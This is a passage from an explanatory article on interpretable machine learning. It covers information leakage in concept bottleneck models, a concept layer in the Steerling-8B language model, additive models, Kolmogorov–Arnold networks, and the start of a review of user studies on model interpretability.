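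Training can reward this behaviour. In joint training, a program adjusts the encoder and the predictor together to minimise

λ × concept error + label error,

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. Changing a score from 0.70 to 0.71 hardly affects the concept error, but it can remove most of the label error.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before the predictor uses it would remove the difference between A and B. Each concept could then pass on only a yes or a no, but that answer could still carry information about something other than the concept. If a bird's wings are hard to see, the encoder might output "black" for birds over water and "white" for birds in trees. The rounded value would then reveal something about habitat, which could help the predictor identify the species. With 100 concepts, the predictor would have 100 such answers to use.

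*Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which rounded concepts still leaked, though less than unrounded ones. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats rounded models as free of leakage by definition. The papers disagree partly because the predictor in the second paper's rounded models is trained only on the true concept values, so it could not learn what the encoder's mistakes reveal.

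A long list of concepts can also hide the problem, because a model with enough concepts can classify well even if their names mean nothing. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) considers images that a network has already summarised as d numbers, with flat boundaries separating the classes. If the "concepts" are random directions in that space, a number of them proportional to d will almost certainly keep the classes separable.

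*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a simple test for leakage, which is to retrain a model after shuffling the concept labels among the images. The labels then carry no information about the image or its class. With ten equally common classes, a model that relies on what its concepts mean should be right only 10 per cent of the time, and any higher accuracy is a sign of leakage.

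### Comparing learned concepts with true ones

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage by asking how much more a learned concept reveals about the label than the true concept does. They use mutual information, written I(a; b), which is the amount by which knowing a reduces uncertainty about b. The total uncertainty about the label y is H(y). For a true concept c and its learned score ĉ, the leakage is

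(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y),

or zero if this is negative. In the example of species A and B, suppose the two are equally common, so there is one bit of uncertainty about the label. True wing colour removes none of it and the learned score removes all of it, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. The researchers average this over all the concepts. They use a similar score for information that one learned concept carries about another.

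The researchers showed that a leakage measure is needed because equally accurate models can respond differently when their concepts are corrected. Two models trained on artificial pictures of coloured shapes both scored 100 per cent on the concepts and on the label. When the researchers replaced the concept scores with the true values, one model stayed accurate, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33 per cent. Across eight data sets, models with higher leakage scores tended to lose more accuracy in this test, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.84. The score is therefore a useful warning but doesn't replace testing the corrections directly.

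The researchers also looked for causes of leakage. Giving the concepts more weight in training reduced leakage, but never to zero. Removing concepts that the task needed increased it in 14 of 15 comparisons, and using a predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9.

The last result is a problem for the interpretability hypothesis. Designers often choose a weighted sum as the predictor because people can read it. If the true relation between concepts and label isn't a weighted sum, the encoder can distort the concept scores to compensate. The predictor is then still easy to read, but the concept names describe its inputs less accurately.

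### What concept embedding models pass on

Many newer models replace each concept's single score with a list of numbers. For each concept, a concept embedding model computes two lists from the image, one for when the concept is present and one for when it is absent. It mixes them according to the predicted probability that the concept is present, and the predictor uses the result. If that prediction is corrected, the predictor receives only one of the two lists, but that list still comes from the image and can contain almost any information about it.

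Parisini and colleagues found that these models were more accurate when the lists contained more information about the label. Accuracy on the concepts was unrelated to accuracy on the label. They also cite an earlier experiment on bird photographs in which removing up to 90 per cent of the concepts barely changed label accuracy. The named concepts therefore seem to contribute little to these models' accuracy.

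Two further findings make the models harder to trust. Training them harder on the concepts increased the information each list held about other concepts, whereas it reduced leakage between concepts in plain bottlenecks. On two of five data sets, the list for a concept's true value revealed more about the label than the list for its false value. Training includes corrected concepts, so the models can learn to put label information in the list that a correction will select. A correction may then improve the prediction without the model using the concept as a person would.

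The leakage scores can also mislead, because a model can score low by not using its concepts to predict the label. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the scores for four designs, each trained once. For leakage about the label, a plain bottleneck scored 0.052 and a concept embedding model 0.098. An energy-based model scored only 0.002, because it predicted the label from the image and not from its concepts.

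### Whether the usual training creates a bottleneck at all

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) argues that leakage follows from the training objective rather than from careless training. The concept error requires each internal value to contain enough information to recover its concept, but does not prevent it from containing other information. In principle, a value could encode the entire image and still fully satisfy the objective.

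Their remedy adds a third term to the training loss, which penalises any part of an internal value that the true concept cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the term pulls the value towards 3 when the concept is present and towards −3 when it is absent. They also add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. The noise would hide a difference as small as that between 0.70 and 0.71, and the loss term would penalise a larger one.

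To test the remedy, they left some features of each image off the concept list and measured how much the internal values revealed about them. The leakage columns below show the average percentage of uncertainty about the unlisted features that the values removed, beyond what the true concepts already explained. The last two columns show accuracy on the label:

| Data set | Leakage, ordinary network | Leakage, plain bottleneck | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, plain bottleneck | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
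|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (MPI3D) | 35.0% | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes (Shapes3D) | 45.5% | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 19.8% | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds (CUB) | 3.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals (AwA2) | 1.5% | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

In the first two rows' tasks, the listed concepts provide little information about the label, yet the plain bottleneck was almost never wrong. Most of its accuracy must have come from information that the concepts were not supposed to carry. A user who saw only accurate concepts and accurate labels would have had no reason to suspect this.

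The remedy worked much less well on the photographs in CIFAR-10, where even the strongest penalty removed little of the leakage. On the shapes data, a weaker penalty reduced measured leakage to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. The concepts alone support only about 30 per cent accuracy, so information about the label was evidently still getting through in a form that the measure hardly detected.

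These limits arise because the added term is only a preference, so each user has to choose its strength and check the result. When the researchers corrected some but not all of the concepts, models with weak or medium penalties improved the most, while corrections sometimes made plain bottlenecks less accurate. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that another leakage penalty reduced leakage about the label by 30 per cent and also improved the accuracy of the concepts.

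### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Removing leakage lowers accuracy only slightly if the concepts contain everything the label depends on. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) compared plain bottlenecks with ordinary networks on photographs of 200 bird species. With all 112 concepts, the bottleneck was 71.0 per cent accurate and the ordinary network 71.2 per cent. With a random quarter of the concepts, the bottleneck's accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent. A concept embedding model, which allows far more leakage, still reached 74.4 per cent.

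In practice, concept lists are usually incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every feature that a future task will need. A list of animal features without "scales", for example, is a poor basis for recognising reptiles. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that a useful model has to leak when the list is incomplete, because the true concepts lack information needed to predict the label.

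His main example is a hybrid model with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra unnamed values. It identified 73.3 per cent of birds correctly, compared with 47.6 per cent for a model that used the 22 concepts without leakage.

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. First, the unnamed part of the model must contain the information about the label that the concepts lack. Second, each concept's own information about the label must be in the part of the model that a correction changes. The second condition is hard to enforce directly, so he adds to the training loss the label error that remains when every concept is set to its true value. He then expects the network's tendency towards simple solutions to make the model meet the condition.

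With this term, several leaky models that had barely responded to corrections began to improve when corrected. The hybrid model's predictor also came to use the concepts much as the leak-free model did. For each species, he compared the five largest weights in the two predictors and found that 4.31 matched on average, against 4.45 for two leak-free models trained from different random starts. Without the added term, 2.01 matched.

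He concludes that both kinds of model explain their predictions only partially, so there is little reason to choose the less accurate one. This is a strong argument if users mainly want accuracy and some ability to correct the model, but it is weaker as a defence of interpretability. The leak-free model's 22 values and their weights fully determine its answer, even when that answer is wrong. The hybrid's answer also depends on 500 values that nobody can name, and hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones.

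How much leakage matters depends on how the model is used. Parisini and colleagues describe a model that recommends cancer treatment from biopsy images, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. If the cancer has spread, the right treatment may depend on facts that none of these concepts covers. A leaky model might store signs of the spread in its score for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrected that score would then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the correction.

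### Corrections that make predictions worse

The defence of leakage relies on tests in which someone eventually corrects every concept. A model may have hundreds of concepts, so a real user will probably correct only a few. In *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026), Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, studied what happens when only some concepts have been corrected.

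Correcting a mistaken concept value can make a prediction worse if the rest of the model has adapted to the encoder's mistakes. Suppose a model estimates a bird's weight and adds 50 grams for a hooked beak. The encoder often misses hooked beaks in one species, so the model has learned to add 50 grams for that species through an unnamed value. If someone then corrects the value for "hooked beak", the model adds the 50 grams twice.

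Verghese and colleagues proved that the two conditions for benign leakage don't prevent such harm. They constructed cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds arbitrarily closely, yet correcting a concept raises the average squared error by an arbitrarily large amount. The proof doesn't cover cases where both conditions hold exactly, but the definition of benign leakage only requires them to hold approximately.

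They then trained hybrid models on bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts, and corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's added term, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the model at some point did worse than it had with no corrections. The harm was generally greater for sets of concepts that explained less of the label.

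The typical damage was smaller than the figure of 91.2 per cent suggests, since the largest increase in loss along the way averaged only 0.0054. Because this is an average over images, it does not show how often a correction turned a right answer about a bird into a wrong one.

The researchers reduced the problem by adding another training term that penalises any increase in error when one more concept is set to its true value. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4 per cent, and the average largest increase fell to 0.0004. Accuracy before any corrections was 78.1 per cent, about the same as without either added term. Since just over half the orders still included a harmful point, a user cannot assume that each true correction will help.

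### Concept models on unfamiliar images

There is little evidence that a model that predicts from concepts such as wing colour and beak shape performs better on unfamiliar images than one that is free to use any pattern in the pixels. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ordinary networks with concept models on data from the same source as the training data, and the best concept models did about as well or somewhat better. In their main results under distribution shift, they compared concept models only with one another.

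Those results do show that named concepts offer limited protection against noise. On the birds task with a quarter of the concepts, corrupting 5 per cent of the pixels cut the concept embedding model's accuracy from 74.4 to 24.1 per cent. The bottleneck restricts how the model gets from concepts to a label, but not how the encoder extracts those concepts from the pixels. Noise can therefore cause errors in the concepts before they reach the predictor, much as the encoders in the disentanglement experiments encoded unfamiliar combinations incorrectly.

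There is some evidence that models with stricter bottlenecks are less affected by misleading clues. In one test, each species appeared against a typical background during training, and the researchers removed this link in the test images. With a complete list of concepts and no corrections, the most accurate model tested was one whose representation of each concept does not depend on the image. The researchers suggest that such representations stop information about the background from reaching the predictor, but they did not test this explanation separately.

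Corrections might restore a model's accuracy when its encoder fails. For example, a radiologist may still recognise a bone spur in an X-ray that is too noisy for the network. In a plain bottleneck, correcting a concept replaces its score with a fixed number, whatever the image looks like. Once an expert has corrected every concept, the predictor receives the same inputs for a noisy image as for a clean one. Accuracy on noisy images of birds therefore rose to the same level as accuracy on clean ones.

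Concept embedding models did not recover in this way. Even after the researchers had corrected every concept, accuracy was much lower on noisy images than on clean ones. The lists of numbers that a correction selects still come from the noisy image, so they contain patterns that were absent from the predictor's training data. The extra information in these lists compensates for missing concepts on familiar images, but it makes corrections less effective on unfamiliar ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this *leakage poisoning*.

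The proposed compromise, MixCEM, represents each concept by a fixed list of numbers plus an adjustment that depends on the image. The model multiplies the adjustment by one minus its uncertainty about the concept. If it assigns almost all the probability to black wings, the adjustment has nearly its full effect. If it assigns equal probability to black and white, the adjustment disappears. Unfamiliar images tend to make the model less certain, so it should use leaked information mainly when it is reliable.

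MixCEM was about as accurate as the concept embedding model on familiar images and responded much better to corrections on noisy ones. On most tasks, its corrected accuracy was near or above the accuracy achievable from the corrected concepts alone, a level the other leaky models usually did not reach. Corrections did not always bring MixCEM back to its accuracy on familiar images. The method also relies on the model being uncertain when it is wrong, and on an expert being able to recognise the concept in the damaged image.

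A model with a hard limit on what reaches the predictor therefore extrapolates clearly better than one that leaks freely, but only if it has a good list of concepts and someone is available to correct them.

### A concept layer in a language model

The bird models have at most a few hundred concepts. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, a language model into which the company Guide Labs built a concept layer. The model has about eight billion parameters and learned to write by restoring missing words in text.

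No suitable list of concepts existed for general text, so the company built a system to produce one. The system extracted hundreds of millions of tags from documents and merged them into more than 33,000 concepts, including topics such as Mediterranean cuisine and features of style such as sarcasm. A trained program then labelled passages totalling over a trillion tokens.

The concept layer sits between the main network and the step that scores each possible next word or symbol. It has three parts: named concepts, concepts that the model discovers without labels, and a residual for anything that neither covers. The score for a word is the sum of their contributions. If the word "salt" gets 2.1 from "cooking", 0.9 from unnamed concepts and 0.3 from the residual, its score is 3.3, and removing the contribution from "cooking" lowers it to exactly 1.2.

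The layer restricts the model much less than a plain bottleneck would, because it lets unnamed information through. This seems sensible, since no list of concepts could cover everything that affects the next word. However, a small residual isn't enough to make the output understandable, because much of the score could still come from unnamed concepts.

Guide Labs trained models with and without the concept layer across a thousandfold range of computation. The layer slightly reduced predictive accuracy, but the gap did not grow with scale. On average benchmark scores, Steerling-8B came within about 10 per cent of open models of similar size that had used 2 to 16 times as much computation. These results are good evidence that adding a concept layer to a large model reduces its performance only slightly. They don't support the generalisation hypothesis, because the layer did not improve predictive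 accuracy.

Larger models also did better on all four of the company's measures of interpretability. They predicted the concept labels more accurately, separated named from unnamed concepts more cleanly, relied less on the residual, and had internal representations of concepts that matched the names more closely. This is notable because models are commonly expected to become harder to understand as they grow. But a more capable model would probably predict any set of labels better, so label accuracy in particular is weak evidence that the labels explain the output.

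Training a concept to match labels does not guarantee that the named idea causes the output. The labels describe what a passage is about and contain no information about why one word follows another. The value for "cooking" is part of the sum that produces the score for "salt", but it may also contain other information, which may be what raises the score. Guide Labs acknowledges this risk and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. In such a case, the concept's contribution to the score would still be calculated exactly, but its name would only partly describe what contributed.

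A related problem is that nearly all of the model's computation happens before the concept layer. The main network might already have selected the word "salt" and then produced a high value for "cooking" because the two usually go together. Guide Labs therefore does not claim that people can understand the whole model.

Experiments could test whether a concept's name is accurate. For the "sports" concept, a test could use pairs of passages that are equally about sport but differ in whether the athlete is a man or a woman. If the concept's contribution to the word "he" changes within a pair, its value encodes something besides sport.

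## Networks built from one-variable functions that can be plotted

Additive models avoid the problem of leakage when their inputs are already named quantities, such as age or blood pressure. They have the form

y = β + f₁(x₁) + … + fₖ(xₖ),

where β is a constant and each function uses only one input. In a neural additive model, each function is a small network, and training adjusts all of them together.

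Someone with a plot of each function can work out any prediction by reading off the heights and adding them to β. If β is −2, and an age of 70 contributes 1.5 and a blood pressure of 130 contributes 0.8, then the total is 0.3, which the logistic function converts to a risk of about 57 per cent. The plots are faithful to the model because they show its entire computation.

The shape of a curve can be informative too. In *Explainable Neural Networks with Guarantee*, Ledent and Liu (2025) give the example of a heart-disease model whose curve for systolic blood pressure rises sharply at 120, which would point to a threshold there. Their network also selects a few inputs from a long list. They prove that, if the curves are not too steep, the number of training examples the network needs grows in proportion to the number of inputs selected, but only logarithmically with the number available. Like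 the other bounds of this kind, this one covers only data from the same distribution as the training data.

### What a sum leaves out

The simplest function that an additive model cannot represent is x₁ × x₂. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, uses a check that shows why. For two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, it calculates

f(0, 0) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(1, 1).

In an additive model, every height on every curve is added once and subtracted once, so the result is zero. For the product, the result is 1, so no choice of curves can reproduce the product, even at these four points.

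Di Cecco also turned the check into a penalty that discourages an ordinary network from combining inputs in this way. The table shows test errors on six data sets, averaged over three runs. Errors are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Unrestricted network | Neural additive model | Additive trees | Network with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, California | 0.282 | 0.388 | 0.338 | 0.328 |
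| House prices, Boston | 9.90 | 15.91 | 13.27 | 10.65 |
| Bicycle rentals | 0.373 | 0.478 | 0.425 | 0.377 |
| Wine quality | 0.534 | 0.500 | 0.412 | 0.448 |
| Age of abalone | 4.74 | 5.05 | 4.71 | 4.40 |
| Concrete strength | 64.2 | 80.1 | 32.3 | 70.4 |

The unrestricted network was the most accurate on the first three tasks. Californian house prices depend on latitude and longitude jointly, which no sum of separate curves can capture. On wine and concrete, additive trees did much better than the unrestricted network. On three medical data sets with 303 to 768 patients, all but one of the additive results beat the unrestricted network.

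The result on concrete is hard to credit to the restriction alone. The neural additive model and the additive trees both represent only sums of one-variable functions, yet the neural model had 2.5 times the error of the trees. Di Cecco suggests that trees suit this task because they fit sudden steps easily, and the effect of curing age has sharp thresholds. A method's bias towards some admissible functions over others can matter as much as the restriction itself.

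The penalty removed between 74 and 98 per cent of the measured interaction between inputs, and it usually reduced accuracy less than a strict sum did. But a plot for one input is only approximate, because its shape still depends slightly on the values of the other inputs.

### Different plots for the same predictions

Two additive models with different plots can make the same predictions. For example, adding 5 to one curve and subtracting 5 from another doesn't change the predictions. Programs deal with this by shifting every curve so that its average is zero.

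Correlated inputs cause a more serious problem. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are readings from two thermometers in the same room and are always equal. The formulas 2x₁, 2x₂ and 5x₁ − 3x₂ then make identical predictions on every example. The plot for x₂ is flat in the first model, rises in the second and falls in the third, and no amount of data from that room can show which is right. The three models also extrapolate differently. If someone moves the second thermometer, so that x₁ is 3 and x₂ is 1, the models predict 6, 2 and 12.

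Additive models that use different inputs can fit the data almost equally well when those inputs are closely related but not identical. Zhang, Martinelli and John (2025) showed this in *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* with artificial data in which one input, X₅, was roughly the square of another, X₃. The target depended on the cube of X₅, which is close to the sixth power of X₃. A neural additive model that used X₅ had an error of 0.528, compared with 0.539 for one that used X₃ instead. Random noise in the target accounted for about 0.5 of each. Someone who saw only the second model would attribute the effect to the wrong input.

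*Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) proposes penalising correlation between the fitted curves. In a test with two fully correlated inputs, the curves became uncorrelated but still had a clear nonlinear relationship, so a reader could not treat them as separate effects. Zhang and colleagues recommend letting experts choose from several good models instead of giving them only one.

### How much fitted models disagree

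*How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (Chang, Tan and colleagues, 2020) compared ways of fitting additive models on ten data sets. It measured accuracy by AUC, the percentage of the time a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The four best methods averaged between 86.4 and 86.6, but their plots could differ greatly.

Two models of reoffending among defendants in Florida had similar AUCs, 74.5 and 74.3, but the first showed no effect of race on the predicted chance of reoffending and the second showed a strong effect. The first came from a method that repeatedly picks the most useful input, so it tends to ignore a weaker input when correlated inputs carry the same information. Its flat curve for race therefore does not show that its predictions are unrelated to race.

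Some of the differences depended on which shapes each method can fit easily. In intensive care data, trees showed the risk of death dipping at blood pressures near 175, 200 and 225, but splines, which are smooth curves, did not. Chang and colleagues attribute the dips to doctors starting more aggressive treatment at those levels.

The researchers then replaced the real outcomes with artificial ones generated from known curves. Each method tended to recover curves of its own type best. When the true blood-pressure curve was smooth, the trees still produced a jump at 225 and a drop at 175. So at least part of the pattern in the real data may come from the method rather than the doctors.

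Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring and Interacting with the Set of Good Sparse Generalized Additive Models*, approximated the Rashomon set of additive models for a fixed division of each input into intervals. In the same intensive-care data, their best model had a deep dip in risk where a measure of blood oxygen was around 330. They sampled 10,000 models that fitted almost equally well. The dip appeared in 7,012 of them, and some of the others had an upward jump instead.

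Zhong and colleagues suggest that the curve was unstable because only about one patient in 8,000 fell in that interval. Chang and colleagues had attributed a similar dip at 332 to missing measurements. Doctors usually don't measure blood oxygen in healthier patients, and whoever prepared the data had filled in the missing values with the average, 332. The two explanations are hard to reconcile, because many patients should have a value that was filled in for everyone unmeasured, but the two studies may have divided the range differently.

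Different models sometimes agree on the shape of a curve. In data on diabetes, Zhong and colleagues found that glucose was the most important input in every good model, and its curve kept nearly the same rising shape even in the models where it mattered most and least. Di Cecco also found that several very different fitting methods produced similar curves. A reader can have more confidence in a curve that stays similar across models or fitting methods, but a single fitted model does not show which of its curves would do so.

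### Adding layers of curves

Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, or KANs, keep the one-variable curves but allow inputs to interact. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *KAN*, based them on a theorem by the mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold. It states that any continuous function of n inputs on a bounded region can be written as

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ_q Φ_q(Σ_p φ_{q,p}(x_p)),

where q runs from 1 to 2n + 1 and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one variable. Each inner sum is an additive model. The outer functions transform these sums, and the formula adds the results.

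The product that a single sum cannot represent needs only two such layers:

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)².

With inputs of 3 and 5, this gives 16 − 1 = 15. The first layer consists of four straight lines and the second of two parabolas.

The functions the theorem requires can be too jagged for people to read or for any practical network to learn. Liu and colleagues therefore allow any number of layers, hoping that functions in science usually have a smooth form. In a KAN, each connection (or edge) applies its own learned curve instead of multiplying by a weight, and each node adds up its inputs. The curves are usually splines, which are short polynomial pieces joined smoothly.

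To obtain a formula, a user first trains the network and prunes edges that contribute little. A program then fits a·g(bx + c) + d to each remaining curve, trying every operation g in a library that includes sine, exponential and square. It replaces each curve with the best match and combines the results into one formula. If a network has learned sin(x₁) + x₂², for example, two edges should remain, one shaped like a sine wave and the other like a parabola.

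Even an exact KAN may not have a unique diagram. The product x₁x₂ can also be written as ½(x₁ + x₂)² − ½(x₁² + x₂²), which has parabolas in the first layer as well as the second. This ambiguity, unlike the one in the thermometer example, doesn't depend on correlated inputs. An earlier design, from *Enhancing Explainability of Neural Networks through Architecture Constraints* (Yang, Zhang and Sudjianto, 2019), applies curves to weighted sums of the inputs and requires the sets of weights to be at right angles to one another. That rule allows the first version, whose weights are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and excludes the second. The paper also gives the conditions under which the parts of the model are unique.

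### A restriction on form more than on function

KANs with enough layers and edges exclude very few functions. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, cite a proof that KANs built from straight-line pieces can reproduce any ReLU network exactly on a bounded region. An ordinary network whose activation is the cube of a ReLU can likewise reproduce any KAN made only of cubic splines, though it may need many more weights. The KAN design therefore mainly restricts how a network represents a function, and some functions need fewer weights than others when represented this way.

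Liu and colleagues proved that, if a function has a sufficiently smooth KAN form, the error of the best KAN with cubic splines shrinks at least as fast as 1/G⁴, where G is the number of pieces in each curve. Doubling G divides this upper bound on the error by 16, however many inputs there are. This looked like a major advantage because many methods need rapidly growing numbers of parameters as inputs are added, a problem known as the curse of dimensionality.

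Ni and colleagues argue that the advantage comes from the functions being approximated, not from the network. Ordinary networks can also avoid the curse of dimensionality on functions built from steps that each use few inputs, if the networks' connections match those steps. On broader classes of smooth functions, KANs suffer from the curse too. For functions whose values and first derivatives never exceed 1 in size, the proof implies that if the allowed error is fixed at a small enough value, the minimum number of parameters at least doubles with each added input.

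They also trained both kinds of network on functions whose structure they could control. KANs had a strong advantage when each nonlinear part used one input, but the advantage could shrink sharply when a part combined several inputs. With few parameters available, ordinary networks often did better on these combinations. KANs therefore seem to help most when the problem is close to additive.

### Comparisons with ordinary networks

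An edge in a KAN has many more parameters than an edge in an ordinary network. With cubic splines of five pieces, the standard design has 11 per edge, so comparing networks of the same shape would favour the KAN. In *KAN or MLP*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) instead compared networks with equal numbers of parameters or equal amounts of computation.

Ordinary networks did better than KANs on six of eight general machine-learning data sets, all eight image data sets and both audio data sets. On one of two text data sets, which did better depended on how the researchers measured network size. KANs did better on seven of eight tests of fitting known formulas when both kinds of network had the same number of parameters, but the two performed about equally when they used the same amount of computation.

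Yu and colleagues then gave ordinary networks trainable spline activations, and these networks matched or beat KANs on every formula. The advantage therefore seems to come from adjustable curves rather than from putting a separate curve on every edge, which is the feature meant to make KANs readable.

Later comparisons are mixed:

- *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) reports that KANs were more accurate on nine of twelve classification data sets.
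- *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026) found ordinary networks slightly but consistently better, although the best KAN was much smaller and faster to train.
- Dahal, Murad and Rahimi (2025), in *Efficiency Bottlenecks of Convolutional Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, found that KAN versions of image networks did fairly well on handwritten digits but fell far behind on ImageNet. The comparison there was somewhat uneven, because the ordinary network came already trained.

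Tuning may explain some of the disagreement. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) tests networks on finding the lowest-energy state of a physical system. A KAN reached an energy 0.0009 lower than an ordinary network with default settings. When the ordinary network used a different activation and the best learning rate, the difference fell below 0.0001, and which network did better depended on whether the researchers limited the number of training passes or the training time.

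### What happens outside the training range

Direct tests of KANs outside their training range seem to be rare. *Scientific Machine Learning with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025), a survey, describes one in which KANs and ordinary networks predicted how sand deforms under unfamiliar sequences of loading. That test covers only one material, and there is a general reason to expect KANs to have trouble outside their training range.

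In Liu and colleagues' design, each edge computes a weighted sum of a spline and a fixed curve, x/(1 + e^(−x)). The spline is zero outside a limited interval around the training data, so only the fixed curve remains beyond it. That curve is nearly a straight line far to the right and nearly zero far to the left, so an edge that has learned several waves of a sine curve within the interval can't continue them beyond it. Neural additive models with ReLU activations have a similar limitation, because each of their curves eventually becomes straight.

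Replacing the learned curve with an actual sine would fix the extrapolation, which therefore depends on choosing the right operation. In *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, Sovrano, Losavio and colleagues (2026) found that with the usual way of choosing, small changes in the random seed or the network's width often led to different formulas from the same data.

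One cause is that several operations can fit a short piece of curve about equally well once the program stretches and shifts them, as a power law and an exponential did in Aguilar and colleagues' experiment. The standard method also examines each edge separately, so a replacement that fits its own edge's curve well can still spoil the final output. An early mistake also changes the numbers that reach later edges.

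Sovrano and colleagues instead try each operation inside the network. They replace one edge with the operation, briefly retrain the whole network, record the error and restore the network. After trying every operation, they keep the one with the lowest error and move to the next edge. With 20 edges, 15 operations and 100 training steps per trial, this takes 30,000 steps. A faster version learns during training which few operations to try on each edge.

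In the best of several experiments, the slower method's median test error across different settings was 99.8 per cent lower than the standard method's. The researchers had switched off the standard method's optional preference for simple operations, which they considered unreliable. Their method makes the choice of formula more stable, but the formula can still be wrong, as the equation learner's sometimes was.

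### Readability as networks grow

An additive model with ten inputs has ten plots. A KAN with ten inputs, two middle layers of ten nodes and one output has 210 plots (100 + 100 + 10). Each extra middle layer of ten nodes adds 100 plots. Doubling the width of the original two middle layers raises the total from 210 to 620.

The plots also become harder to understand individually. The horizontal axis is a named input such as age in the first layer, but in the second it is a sum of ten transformed inputs, which usually has no name. A rising curve in the second layer does not mean that the prediction rises with age, because the earlier curve for age may fall or other routes through the network may cancel the effect. To follow one prediction, a reader must look up values on all 210 curves in order. This is possible in principle, as it is for an ordinary network, but few people would do it.

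Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Optimized Architectures for Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, try to keep KANs small by starting with more edges and layers than necessary and removing the excess during training. Each edge has a switch, and the training loss adds a penalty for every switch left on. The network can also produce its answer after any layer, so training can discard the later layers.

One of Bagrow and Bongard's starting networks for sin(x + y²) has seven edges in its main layers, but three are enough: a straight line for x, a parabola for y and a sine for their sum. Across formulas, simulated systems and real data, they found that removing edges was not enough by itself, but combining it with a way to choose the depth produced much smaller networks that were at least as accurate as the alternatives. These networks are easier to read when the problem can be described with a few one-variable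 curves, but if the inputs interact in many ways, an accurate KAN still needs many curves.

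## Experiments on whether people understand restricted models

The type of a model and the number of curves or connections in it are only rough guides to whether people can understand it. Lipton argued that the common view of weighted sums as interpretable and deep networks as opaque depends on which of three kinds of transparency one means.

A model can be transparent in three ways. It is simulatable if a person can follow the whole calculation, and decomposable if every input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. It is algorithmically transparent if we understand how its training behaves, for example because we can prove that training always reaches the same solution.

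Weighted sums do well on algorithmic transparency, but a sum with thousands of inputs is no longer simulatable, and one with heavily engineered inputs is no longer decomposable. Designers often need engineered inputs to make a weighted sum as accurate as a deep network, which can use raw inputs that people recognise. For example, Muckley and colleagues' model of concrete strength is easy to calculate because it has a single feature, but few people could say what the fourth root of the concrete's age means. Even the weight on a familiar input can mislead. Lipton notes that in a model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity.

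Different restrictions could provide different kinds of transparency. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of decision trees and searches for short formulas to make models simulatable. It classes additive models as decomposable, because a reader can understand each curve separately even if the full calculation is long. A small circuit in a sparse network could be simulatable. A concept bottleneck is meant to be decomposable at the layer where the concepts have names. A feature map can help or harm decomposability, depending on whether people recognise the transformed inputs. Few of these restrictions make a deep network algorithmically transparent, because the training method usually stays the same.

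Shape constraints and equivariance guarantee a particular property of a model's output, but they don't make the model simulatable or decomposable. Barbiero and colleagues point out that one can determine mathematically whether a model satisfies such a constraint. Experiments with people are needed to test whether they can predict what the model will do on new inputs.

### Estimating apartment prices with a visible or hidden model

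Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran the largest such test in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021). They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the selling prices of New York apartments with the help of a model, which was always a weighted sum.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people were randomly split into five groups. Two groups had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and two had a model with eight. For each model, one group could see the weights and the other saw only a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw all eight facts about each apartment. The researchers chose the weights and apartments so that the two models nearly always made the same predictions, so differences between the groups came from how the model looked rather than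 the quality of its predictions.

After ten practice apartments, each participant with a model saw twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. The last apartment was invented and had three bathrooms and one bedroom in 726 square feet. The models valued each bathroom at $350,000, so the bathrooms contributed $1.05 million to the $1.5 million prediction. The researchers were confident that this prediction was far too high, although an invented apartment has no true price.

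The table shows the averages that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues report. The first three columns of figures cover the ten ordinary apartments:

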